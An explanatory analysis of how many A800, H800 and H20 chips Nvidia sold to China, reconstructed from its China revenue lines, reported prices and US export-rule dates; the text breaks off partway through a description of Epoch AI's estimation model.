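# Counting Nvidia's China-specific AI chips: A800, H800 and H20 sales estimated from revenue, orders and write-downs

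## The chips, the export rules and what "sold" means

Since 2022, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has made China-specific versions of its data-center chips. It altered the A800, H800 and H20 to meet the US export limits in force at the time. Nvidia reports its earnings in dollars but has never published how many of these chips it sold, so anyone who wants to know how much computing power China bought has to estimate it from revenue, prices and the company's scattered remarks.

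Sales estimates for Nvidia's China-specific chips matter mostly as an input to estimates of China's total AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented foreign computing, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Legal purchases make up a little over 460,000 of the 2.8 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, trusts that part most because the sellers are public companies with published accounts. The chip counts behind the legal figure come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates worldwide sales of AI chips.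 Epoch AI had no shipping records, so it divided estimated revenue by estimated prices, and any error in the result affects the debate over whether the export controls work.

### What Nvidia changed in each chip

The export rules restrict chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they exchange data with their memory and with neighbouring chips. Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, so slow links between them slow it down. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, depends more on memory.

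| Chip | Parent chip | What Nvidia cut | Memory | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | A100 | Link speed between chips | 40 or 80 GB, as in the A100 | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed between chips | 80 GB, as in the H100 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | H100 | Arithmetic speed, to about 15% of the H200's | 96 GB | February 2024 to April 2025; from August 2025 under licence only |
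| H200 | None (sold worldwide) | Nothing | 141 GB | From February 2026, under licence only; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026 |

The start dates for the A800, H800 and H20 are Epoch AI's approximate dates of first shipment. The table also includes the H200, which is not a China-specific chip, because the US government later allowed some sales of it to China and reports often group it with the H20.

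A total count of Nvidia chips is not very informative because the types differ so much. ChinaTalk's count includes about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s, or about thirteen H20s for every H800. But an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, while an H800 counts as a whole one. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the H20s therefore total 224,000 and the H800s 116,000, a ratio of less than two to one.

The H100e doesn't account for link speed, so it counts an H800 as equal to an H100, even though Nvidia designed the H800 specifically to have a slower link. It also understates the H20's value for inference. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put one of the new China-specific chips more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models, and ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably the stronger of the two for that work. An estimate should therefore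 count each type of chip separately and convert to H100e only at the end.

### The export rules in order

Washington first restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022. The dates that matter for counting come after that.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, restricted chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the link-speed limit as 600 gigabytes per second, effective 21 October.
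- October 2023: The Bureau replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance (arithmetic speed weighted by the length of the numbers in bits) and on performance density (the same figure per unit of chip area). Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the A800 and H800 among the products over the new limits.
- April 2025: On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two.
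- July and August 2025: In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. The first licences came in August.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) dates the matching change in licensing policy, to case-by-case review, to January 2026.

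The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between chips without reducing their arithmetic speed. Under the 2023 rule, slowing the links was no longer enough. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, quotes the Bureau as wanting to reach chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications." Nvidia responded with the H20, which has slower arithmetic but keeps fast memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the company had samples ready by 9 November 2023, within weeks of the new rule. But Epoch AI puts the first H20 shipments in February 2024, so an estimate that shows steady China-specific sales through that winter probably misses a real gap.

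A licence requirement, under which a chip may be exported only with government permission, can amount to a ban. The 2022 rule came with a presumption of denial for nearly all Chinese buyers. Since October 2023, a licence has also been required for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Exports to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, need a licence.

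From August 2025, US permission to sell a chip no longer meant that Nvidia would sell it. In its quarterly report for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) says that Chinese government restrictions kept it from selling the H20s and many of the H200s that it had US licences to ship. The dates in the table show when US rules allowed a sale, but for the later entries they are weak evidence that one took place.

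### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year (FY) ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives FY2026 as 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so a report of "H20s shipped in 2025" mostly covers FY2026, not FY2025.

Converting Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters causes smaller errors. The first quarter of FY2026 ran from 27 January to 27 April 2025, and Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in it. Of its 91 days, 64 fall in the first calendar quarter and 27 in the second. Epoch AI interpolates to present its estimates by calendar quarter. Splitting the H20 sales evenly by day would put about $1.4 billion in April to June. But the licence requirement arrived on 9 April. If sales ran at an even pace until that day and then stopped, the April portion was nearer $0.6 billion. At $11,400 a chip,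 Epoch AI's central price for 2025, the two methods differ by about 70,000 H20s. The choice of method doesn't change the running total, but it matters to anyone comparing the timing of Chinese purchases with a change in the rules.

FY2027 runs for 53 weeks. The extra week falls in the fourth quarter, so at an unchanged pace of sales, that quarter's total will be about 8% larger than a normal quarter's.

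### Five counts that go by the name of "sales"

Press reports and analysts use "sales" for at least five different counts: chips ordered by customers, licensed by the US government, recorded by Nvidia as revenue, brought into mainland China, or installed and switched on.

Buyers can withdraw orders, and Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* lists "potential cancellation or deferral of customer purchase orders" among the causes of excess stock. A licence sets a maximum on sales but doesn't require any. The H20 licences of August 2025 had brought in only about $60 million by the time Nvidia published its annual report for FY2026. Similarly, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more buyers held licences for the H200 but deliveries were still negligible.

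Recognised revenue means sales that Nvidia has entered in its accounts, and it is the only one of the five counts that should be called "sold". Nvidia is accountable to auditors and securities regulators for these figures. It can still record a sale well before the chip reaches its final user, because many of its direct customers are distributors and server makers that pass the hardware on. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the location of its direct customer's headquarters.

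Delivery to the mainland means physical import, which may happen long after the sale or never. The H200 is an example. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20). The same article reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The revenue and warehouse figures don't appear to cover the same chips, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and Hopper chips have averaged about $25,000 outside China. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as revenue, or the warehouse figure is wrong.

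A hypothetical order of 1,000 chips shows how the counts can differ. A Chinese internet company places the order in May, and the US government licenses 800 of the chips in July. By the end of its quarter in October, Nvidia has shipped 500 to a server maker in Taiwan and recorded the sale as revenue. The server maker sends 200 to a data center in Malaysia, where the Chinese company leases space, and 300 to Hong Kong. By December, Chinese customs has cleared 120 of those 300, and the other 180 remain in a warehouse. At the end of the year, 90 chips are running in mainland China.

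| Count at the end of the year | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Ordered | 1,000 |
| Licensed | 800 |
| Entered as revenue (sold) | 500 |
| Delivered to the mainland | 120 |
| Installed in the mainland | 90 |

A reporter could call any of these figures "sales to China" and cite a source for it, though the largest is eleven times the smallest. Adding the figures together is a worse mistake than confusing them. An analyst who treats the May order and the October revenue as separate deals would count 1,500 chips in a batch of 1,000. The 200 chips in Malaysia could also be counted twice, once as legal sales and again as foreign computing that Chinese firms use. This is a real risk for the H200, since James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland.

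The five counts were probably much closer in the earlier years. Nvidia needed no licence for the A800 and H800 before October 2023, or for the H20 before April 2025, so the licensed count for those sales is zero. Beijing was also not yet holding back imports as it later did with the H200. Revenue is a reasonable stand-in for chips delivered in that period, with a lag of weeks or months while server makers built the servers, but not from August 2025 onward.

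### From dollars to chips

The basic calculation is one division:

units sold = China revenue for the product ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is Nvidia's revenue from one product divided by the number of chips sold to all buyers. It can differ a good deal from what a particular customer in Shenzhen paid a reseller.

Nvidia seldom discloses the top of that fraction. Epoch AI therefore starts one step further back, from compute revenue, the part of Nvidia's Data Center revenue that comes from chips and servers without the networking equipment:

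units sold = compute revenue × product's share of compute revenue ÷ average selling price

Only compute revenue comes directly from Nvidia's accounts, where it is reported every quarter. Epoch AI infers the product's share of that revenue mostly from what executives say on earnings calls, and takes the price from press reports and analysts. Compute revenue for FY2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI puts the H20's share at roughly 13% and its central price for 2024 at about $12,200, which gives 1.09 million H20s. Each percentage point of share adds or removes about 84,000 chips, so a casual remark on an earnings call can change the estimate substantially.

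The estimate is most reliable for the quarter to 27 April 2025, because Nvidia disclosed its H20 revenue and the share doesn't have to be estimated. The price is still uncertain. Revenue of $4.6 billion equals 354,000 H20s at $13,000 each, or 460,000 at $10,000. Epoch AI's central price gives about 404,000. Adding the 1.09 million for FY2025 brings the total to 1.49 million, close to the 1,495,352 H20s in ChinaTalk's tally. ChinaTalk took its figure from Epoch AI, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The tally's seven digits also overstate its precision, because it depends on a share and a price that nobody outside Nvidia knows to more than two digits.

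Nvidia disclosed neither revenue nor price for the A800 and H800. Epoch AI attributes about 20% of compute revenue through late 2023 to the two chips together. Estimating unit sales then requires dividing that revenue between them, and the split affects the total because a billion dollars buys more than twice as many A800s as H800s.

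## Finding China chip revenue in Nvidia's accounts

The closest figure in Nvidia's accounts to AI chip revenue from China is the line "China (including Hong Kong)", which covers everything the company sells to customers there, including gaming cards. AI chip revenue can be estimated by subtracting everything else from that line, or by using Nvidia's remarks about China's share of its Data Center business instead. Both methods are less precise than they seem, partly because Nvidia changed what the China line measures in late 2025, which added almost $8 billion to the figure for FY2025 alone.

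### Where the figures are

Nvidia files an annual report (Form 10-K) each February and a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) after each of the first three quarters. Both list China revenue in a table of revenue by region, in the note to the financial statements headed "Segment Information". A second table in that note divides worldwide revenue by type of product. No table combines the two, so a reader can find Nvidia's gaming revenue and its China revenue but not its gaming revenue in China.

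Nvidia doesn't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so the fourth-quarter figure has to be calculated by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total. Subtraction also helps with restated figures. For example, the 10-Q for July 2026 gives China revenue for the second quarter and first half of both the current and prior year, so subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first quarter of each year.

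The third place to look is the commentary that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, publishes with each set of results. Nvidia (2026) attached it to a Form 8-K, the form for company announcements, as Exhibit 99.2, after the press release. Kress uses the commentary to explain why revenue rose or fell, so remarks about the H20 or China's share of Data Center revenue are more likely to be there than in the tables.

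In its August 2026 press release, Nvidia (2026) assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China in its outlook for the next quarter. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in that same quarter. Nvidia left China out of its forecast because it was cautious about the licences and Beijing's restrictions, so the forecast should not be entered in a table as zero revenue.

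### China revenue from FY2023 to FY2027

Until the middle of FY2026, Nvidia assigned revenue to a country by billing location, meaning the address on the invoice. Since then it has used the location of the customer's headquarters. The table shows revenue by both methods, in billions of dollars.

| Period | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FY2023 | 5.8 | – |
| FY2024 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
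| FY2025 | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| FY2026 | – | 19.7 |
| First quarter (to 27 April 2025) | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Second quarter (to 27 July 2025) | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Third and fourth quarters together | – | 6.0 |
| FY2027, first quarter (to 26 April 2026) | – | 4.6 |
| FY2027, second quarter (to 26 July 2026) | – | 7.9 |

The *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's FY2026 annual report gives the headquarters figures for full years. According to a footnote, Nvidia made the change in the third quarter of FY2026, which ended on 26 October 2025, and recast earlier years to match. The recast figures go back only to FY2024. The headquarters figure is 20% higher than the billing figure for FY2024 and 46% higher for FY2025, so there is no stable ratio for converting the FY2023 billing figure.

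The full-year billing figures also appear on financial-data websites. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* has FY2023 and FY2025, and Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* has FY2024 and FY2025. These sites are easy to misread. Stock Analysis lists $17.1 billion for FY2025 and $19.7 billion for FY2026 in one column, but the first figure is on the billing basis and the second is on the headquarters basis. On the headquarters basis, China revenue fell by 21% in FY2026, the year that the US cut off the H20, whereas the mixed figures suggest growth of 15%.

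The site's entries between year-ends can also mislead readers, because they appear to be running twelve-month totals rather than quarterly figures. The entry for 27 July 2025 is $19.2 billion, about seven times what Nvidia billed to China in the quarter that ended that day.

### What the line contains besides AI chips

Nvidia's worldwide revenue by end market shows what else could be in the China line. The figures are in billions of dollars.

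| End market | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center: compute | 39.0 | 102.2 | 162.4 |
| Data Center: networking | 8.6 | 13.0 | 31.4 |
| Gaming | 10.4 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| Professional visualization | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Automotive | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| OEM and other | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 |

Only the first row contains AI chips. Networking covers the switches and cables that connect them. Gaming is mainly graphics cards for PCs, professional visualization is graphics chips for workstations, and automotive is chips and software for cars. Nvidia sells all of these in China, and the export rules described in the previous section mostly don't restrict them.

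Compute grew from 64% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in FY2024 to 75% in FY2026. The worldwide share is probably a poor guide to compute's share of revenue in China, where export rules held back compute sales but left gaming cards and car chips largely free to grow.

In the first quarter of FY2027 Nvidia replaced these categories. The revenue table in its 10-Q now divides Data Center by type of customer and puts everything else under "Edge Computing". In Nvidia's restated quarterly figures, Edge Computing comes to $15.3 billion for FY2025, exactly the sum of the last four rows before the total. An analyst can still subtract sales outside Data Center, but the table no longer shows how much of those sales came from gaming, or how much of Data Center revenue came from networking.

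### Billing location, headquarters and Singapore

Neither way of assigning revenue to a country shows where the chips went. The sales below are hypothetical, and the second assumes that Nvidia classifies a subsidiary by its parent company's headquarters, as the size of the revisions suggests.

| Sale | Billing basis | Headquarters basis | Where the goods end up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese internet company buys H20s and gets the invoice in Beijing | China | China | China |
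| The same company has the invoice sent to its Singapore subsidiary | Singapore | China | China |
| A Taiwanese server maker buys H20s and sells the servers in Shenzhen | Taiwan | Taiwan | China |
| A Hong Kong maker of gaming cards buys graphics chips and sells the cards in Europe | China | China | Europe |

The headquarters basis corrects only the second case. It still misses chips that reach China through a foreign server maker and counts goods that a Chinese or Hong Kong company resells elsewhere.

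Billing location is most misleading for Singapore. Nvidia billed about $10.1 billion there in the quarter to July 2025, more than a fifth of its revenue and over three times what it billed to China. Large buyers use Singapore to centralize invoicing, and Nvidia says their goods almost always ship elsewhere. Some readers have still treated the figure as hidden sales to China because it is so large.

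The recast FY2025 figures provide a check on that. Total revenue is the same on both bases, so any revenue removed from one region must have been added to another. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Region, FY2025 | By billing location | By customer headquarters | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Included in "Other" | −23.7 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
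| China (including Hong Kong) | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | −3.5 |

Most of the revenue moved to the United States line. The China line gained $7.9 billion, which would be only a third of the Singapore total even if all of it had come from Singapore invoices. The table shows net changes, so somewhat more could have moved in both directions, but it still shows that Singapore billings were not mainly Chinese purchases. Some of them probably were, because the $7.9 billion came from invoices sent outside China to companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, and Singapore is the only region large enough to have supplied most of it.

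An analyst who uses the headquarters figure should not add anything for Singapore, because the Chinese companies' invoices there are already in it.

Taiwan is a bigger gap in the new basis, because many of the server makers that buy from Nvidia have their headquarters there. Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its Data Center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers in FY2026. Total Taiwan revenue was $42.3 billion, so the other 24% could be as much as $10 billion. It would include sales to end customers in Japan, South-East Asia and the Gulf states, as well as any H20s that a Taiwanese firm built into servers for a Chinese buyer before April 2025. Nvidia has not broken the amount down further.

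### Subtraction and share, worked for FY2024

FY2024 contains most of the A800 and H800 sales. It is a good year to test both methods because the two chips were legal for the first three quarters and banned in the fourth.

The share method multiplies Nvidia's Data Center revenue by China's estimated share of it. Epoch AI estimates that China made up 19% of Data Center sales while the A800 and H800 were on sale. Data Center revenue in the first three quarters of FY2024 was $29.1 billion, and 19% of that is $5.5 billion. This includes networking. Compute was 82% of Data Center revenue over the whole year, so if China bought the usual mix of compute and networking, about $4.5 billion was for chips and servers.

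Applying the 19% to the full year gives $9.0 billion of Data Center sales, or $7.4 billion of compute. Both figures are too high because they ignore the ban's effect on the fourth quarter. That was also the largest quarter of the year, so the error is more than 60%.

The subtraction method starts from the $10.3 billion billed to China and removes gaming, professional, automotive and other products, of which Nvidia sold $13.4 billion worldwide. China's share of those sales is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values. It then removes networking as before. Dollar figures are in billions.

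| Assumed Chinese share of sales outside Data Center | Amount to subtract | China compute revenue, billing basis | China compute revenue, headquarters basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.7 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

On the billing basis, the two methods agree if China took about 36% of Nvidia's sales outside Data Center. That is high but not absurd, since China is a very large market for PC games and electric cars. On the headquarters basis, the share would have to be about 51%, which is harder to believe for Chinese demand alone. That figure is easier to believe if Hong Kong graphics card makers buy chips for cards sold worldwide, as in the fourth hypothetical sale.

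The results should not match exactly in any case, because the methods cover different periods. The share method, as worked here, stops in October, while subtraction covers the full year and so includes revenue from any data-center chips Nvidia could still sell to China after the October 2023 rule.

The share method is the better of the two for this period. Its main input covers only Data Center revenue, so it excludes gaming cards, and rounding the 19% to a whole number changes the estimate by less than $0.2 billion either way. By contrast, a ten-point change in the assumption behind the subtraction method changes that method's estimate by $1.1 billion. But it isn't clear whether Nvidia measured the 19% by invoice address or by destination. If it used invoice addresses, the share leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought through Singapore, and the $4.5 billion estimate is too low.

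#### Why FY2025 is harder

The share method loses most of this advantage for the H20's first year on sale. Epoch AI supports its 13% share for the H20 by noting that China was about 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue. The China billing line for FY2025 is 13.1% of total revenue, so the 13% share looks like that line expressed as a percentage, and it still includes gaming cards and car chips.

Applying China's share of Nvidia's total revenue to the company's compute revenue gives $13.3 billion of H20 sales. This estimate assumes that China's share of AI chip sales equaled its share of Nvidia's other sales, and it leaves only $3.8 billion for all other products billed to China.

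If China took 36% of sales outside Data Center, as in the FY2024 comparison, and 13% of networking, its purchases of those products would total $7.2 billion. Subtracting that from the China line leaves $9.9 billion on the billing basis and $17.8 billion on the headquarters basis. At Epoch AI's central price of $12,200, those amounts equal about 810,000 and 1,460,000 H20s, on either side of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.09 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from whether sales are assigned to China by billing location or by customer headquarters.

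### The quarter without H20s

The subtraction method can be tested against known numbers at one point. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025 and none to China in the next quarter. If the method works, the rest of its China revenue should be about the same in both quarters. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Quarter to 27 April 2025 | Quarter to 27 July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
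| H20 sales to China | 4.6 | 0 |
| China revenue by billing location | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Remainder after H20s | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| China revenue by customer headquarters | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Remainder after H20s | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The remainder tripled in three months when Nvidia's sales are counted by billing location, but fell by a fifth when the same sales are counted by headquarters location.

Ordinary growth in other products can't explain the jump from $0.9 billion to $2.8 billion. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside Data Center rose by only $0.7 billion between the two quarters. Data Center revenue rose by $2.0 billion, and Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* (2025) reports a 1% fall in compute, so networking revenue rose by roughly $2.3 billion. But Epoch AI quotes Nvidia attributing much of its networking growth to links inside Blackwell systems, and the US did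 not allow Blackwell sales to China. Some Chinese buyers may have turned to gaming cards when they could no longer get H20s, though probably not on this scale.

A more likely explanation is that Nvidia billed a large part of the $4.6 billion of H20 revenue to Chinese companies' addresses abroad. The $0.9 billion remainder would then be wrong, because it assumes that Nvidia billed all of that revenue to China. In the April quarter, revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers exceeded revenue billed to China by $4.1 billion. In the July quarter, with the H20 gone, the gap was $1.2 billion.

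Between the April and July quarters, revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers fell by $5.7 billion, and revenue billed to China accounted for a little under half of the fall. If H20 invoices divided in the same proportion, roughly $2.2 billion of the $4.6 billion in H20 revenue was billed to China. That would leave $3.3 billion of other revenue billed to China in the April quarter, much closer to July's $2.8 billion. This split is an inference from two quarters, since Nvidia has not said where it sent the H20 invoices.

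The test also shows how wrong an estimate could have been without the disclosure. An analyst who knew only Nvidia's China revenue might have taken the July quarter's figure as the normal level of other sales and counted everything above it in the April quarter as H20 sales.

| Basis | Estimated H20 revenue | Error against $4.6 billion | H20s at $11,400 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing location | $2.7 billion | 41% too low | About 240,000 |
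| Customer headquarters | $5.7 billion | 23% too high | About 500,000 |

The disclosed revenue gives about 404,000 chips at that price. The headquarters basis is closer, and its error is in the expected direction because other sales to Chinese customers also fell. The price is the same in every row, so it causes neither error.

Worldwide H20 revenue is not always the same as China H20 revenue, even though Nvidia designed the chip for that market. Daily Sabah reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the July quarter. Sales had been $4.6 billion the quarter before, which suggests that Nvidia still sold around $0.6 billion of H20s in the July quarter to someone outside China.

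#### Later quarters

Nvidia has since had more quarters with almost no AI chip sales to China, which show how much the rest of the headquarters line varies on its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Data Center chip sales to China were essentially nil in the quarter to October 2025 and that Nvidia expected no change in the next quarter. The headquarters line still averaged $3.0 billion a quarter over that half-year.

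Nvidia's reported China revenue then rose to $4.55 billion in the first quarter of FY2027 and $7.9 billion in the second. Nvidia put its Hopper shipments to China in the second quarter at less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so at least $7.0 billion of the China revenue came from other products. Nvidia's sales outside Data Center were $7.2 billion worldwide that quarter, and Chinese companies can't have bought nearly all of them. Several billion dollars of the China revenue must therefore have come from Data Center products other than the licensed chips.

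The 10-Q does not identify these products. They may be networking equipment, or chips that a server maker headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought for machines it sold to customers in other countries. In either case, the headquarters line for 2026 is a poor measure of how many AI chips reached China, and a rise in it is not evidence of new chip sales.

For the A800 and H800, the line is most useful as a rough check on the share method. For the H20, one quarter's disclosed revenue is more useful than any estimate made by subtraction, and the FY2025 figure is still an estimate, between $10 billion and $18 billion. The worst mistake is to treat the whole line as AI chip revenue. In FY2026, H20 sales to China made up at most $4.7 billion of the $19.7 billion. Dividing the full amount by $11,400 per H20 would give 1.7 million chips, when Nvidia sold China about 410,000 that year.

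## Turning revenue into units with prices and product mix

Published prices for the H20 range from $10,000 to more than $24,000 per chip, so dividing the same revenue by the lowest and highest prices gives unit counts that differ by a factor of more than two. Most of the spread arises because some sources quote what Nvidia charges distributors, others what distributors ask for a card, and others what buyers pay for an eight-chip server. The calculation should use Nvidia's average revenue per chip, which the company has not published for any China-specific chip.

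### What the reported prices measure

The table groups the evidence by what the buyer was paying for. All prices are per chip.

| Kind of price | A800 | H800 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip alone, at or near Nvidia's price | About $10,000 (2023) | No direct report | $12,000–15,000 (February 2024); $12,000–13,000 (July 2024); $10,000–12,000 (September 2025) |
| Price of an eight-chip server, divided by eight | No direct report | About $35,000 (early 2023) | About $24,400 (February 2024); $19,000–22,400 (May 2024) |
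| Street price in China | $12,400–16,800 (mid-2023) | $35,000–70,000 (mid-2023) | $15,300 (February 2024); $13,800 (May 2024) |
| Range in Epoch AI's model | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–35,000 | $10,000–15,000 for 2024; $10,000–13,000 for 2025 |

The A800 price comes from a single order. Malay Mail (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion. That works out to $10,000 per chip, though rounding alone would allow anything from about $9,000 to $11,000. It is still the best A800 price available because it reflects what large customers agreed to pay, but it can't be used to check the size of the order it was derived from. Smaller buyers probably paid more, and Epoch AI allows for that by giving the A800 the same range as the A100, $10,000 to $15,000.

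Street prices are much less useful. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* reports that the A800's price rose from 90,000 to 110,000 yuan in two weeks of 2023 on rumours of a ban. A month later, Shilov's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China* put it at 120,000 yuan, or $16,800. A reseller who already held stock would have kept the increase, and Nvidia's revenue from those chips would not have changed. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by $16,800 instead of $10,000 lowers the count by 40%.

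The firmest price for the H800 is for a whole server. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's New AI Chip for China Priced Close to Huawei Alternative*, which carries a Reuters report from early 2024, gives about 2 million yuan for an eight-chip server at launch. That is roughly $280,000, or $35,000 per chip, but it also covers processors, memory and other parts, as well as the server maker's and distributor's margins, so it is better read as a ceiling on Nvidia's price. Shilov found one American reseller listing an H800 card at $30,603, which also includes a margin. He also relays Chinese street prices of about $35,000 to $70,000, from a market where the chip was very hard to find, but advises caution in using them.

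The H20 has the most price evidence. According to Asia Financial, Nvidia was pricing distributors' orders at $12,000 to $15,000 per card, and some distributors were advertising the card at about 110,000 yuan ($15,320). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* summarizes the same Reuters report but presents $12,000 to $15,000 as the price distributors would charge. If that were right, Nvidia's price to distributors would be lower.

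Prices then fell. In May 2024, South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024) reported that distributors were selling the H20 for around 100,000 yuan ($13,805), less than Huawei's competing chip. If that price included China's 13% value-added tax, Nvidia and the distributor together received about $12,200. The Irish Times' *Nvidia set to make $12bn from AI chip sales in China* (2024), a Financial Times article, put the H20's price at $12,000 to $13,000 in July. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) put it at $10,000 to $12,000 in September 2025. Nvidia was selling almost no H20s to China by then, so the later range is weak evidence of the price in the large sales of early 2025.

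Articles that give a price for the H20 are not all independent sources. TechPowerUp also gives $12,000, alongside a forecast of over a million chips and a comparison with Huawei's chip, both taken from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Irish Times cites SemiAnalysis for a similar forecast and comparison. The newspaper's figure of $12 billion in expected H20 revenue is the forecast number of chips multiplied by the price, so it doesn't confirm the price. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, told South China Morning Post that the H20 sold for half as much as the H100. SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $24,000 in 2024, which implies an H20 price of $12,000. That price is plausible, but a mistake at SemiAnalysis could account for much of the apparent agreement.

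### The server premium

The server premium is the extra revenue Nvidia gets per chip when it sells a complete server. SemiAnalysis' *AI Server Cost Analysis* puts Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server, the DGX H100, at around $270,000. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $195,000 for the eight H100s in such a server. The remaining $75,000 is a 38% premium over the chips alone.

The same subtraction works for the H20 quotes from February 2024. Eight cards at the advertised 110,000 yuan come to 880,000 yuan, and the server cost 1.4 million yuan. The remaining 520,000 yuan is about $72,000, nearly the same as for the H100. The rest of the server seems to cost about the same whichever chip it holds, so the premium is a larger percentage of the card price when the chips are cheaper. For the H20, it is 59%.

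Subtracting about $75,000 is therefore a safer way to estimate a chip price from a server price than dividing by 1.38. For the H20 server, subtraction gives about $15,000 per chip and division gives $17,700. For the H800 server, subtraction gives $25,600 per chip, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The top of that range is the full server price divided by eight, which Nvidia would have received only if it had sold the complete machine.

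Nvidia's revenue from a chip sale usually doesn't include the price of a complete server. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Ramp* follows a batch of H100s through production. Nvidia ships baseboards, each with eight chips and four switches, to server makers and records the revenue at that point. The server maker then builds the machine and may not record its own sale until three months later. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in 20% of its Data Center revenue, and infers that parts other than the chips made up less than 10%.

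The direction of the bias depends on which price the analyst uses. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 chips, 800 on their own at $10,000 each and 200 in complete servers at $13,800 per chip. Its revenue is $10.76 million.

| Price used | Calculated chips | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000, chip alone | 1,076 | 8% too high |
| $13,800, server price per chip | 780 | 22% too low |

Dividing revenue by a chip price slightly overstates the number of chips, because some of the revenue paid for server parts. Using a server price instead understates it by much more, because Nvidia received less than that for most of the chips. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to cover the premium for server parts rather than estimating it separately.

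### How Epoch AI's model works

The model behind the published counts has five steps.

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue for a fiscal quarter and remove between 1% and 5% for software and rented computing, which Nvidia reports in the same line.
2. Assign each type of chip a share of what remains, mostly from executives' remarks about product transitions and China.
3. Give each chip a price range for the year. The model treats prices as log-normal, so a price 1.2 times the central value is as far out as the central value divided by 1.2. The central price is the square root of the low price times the high price. For the H20 in 2024 that is √($10,000 × $15,000), or about $12,200.
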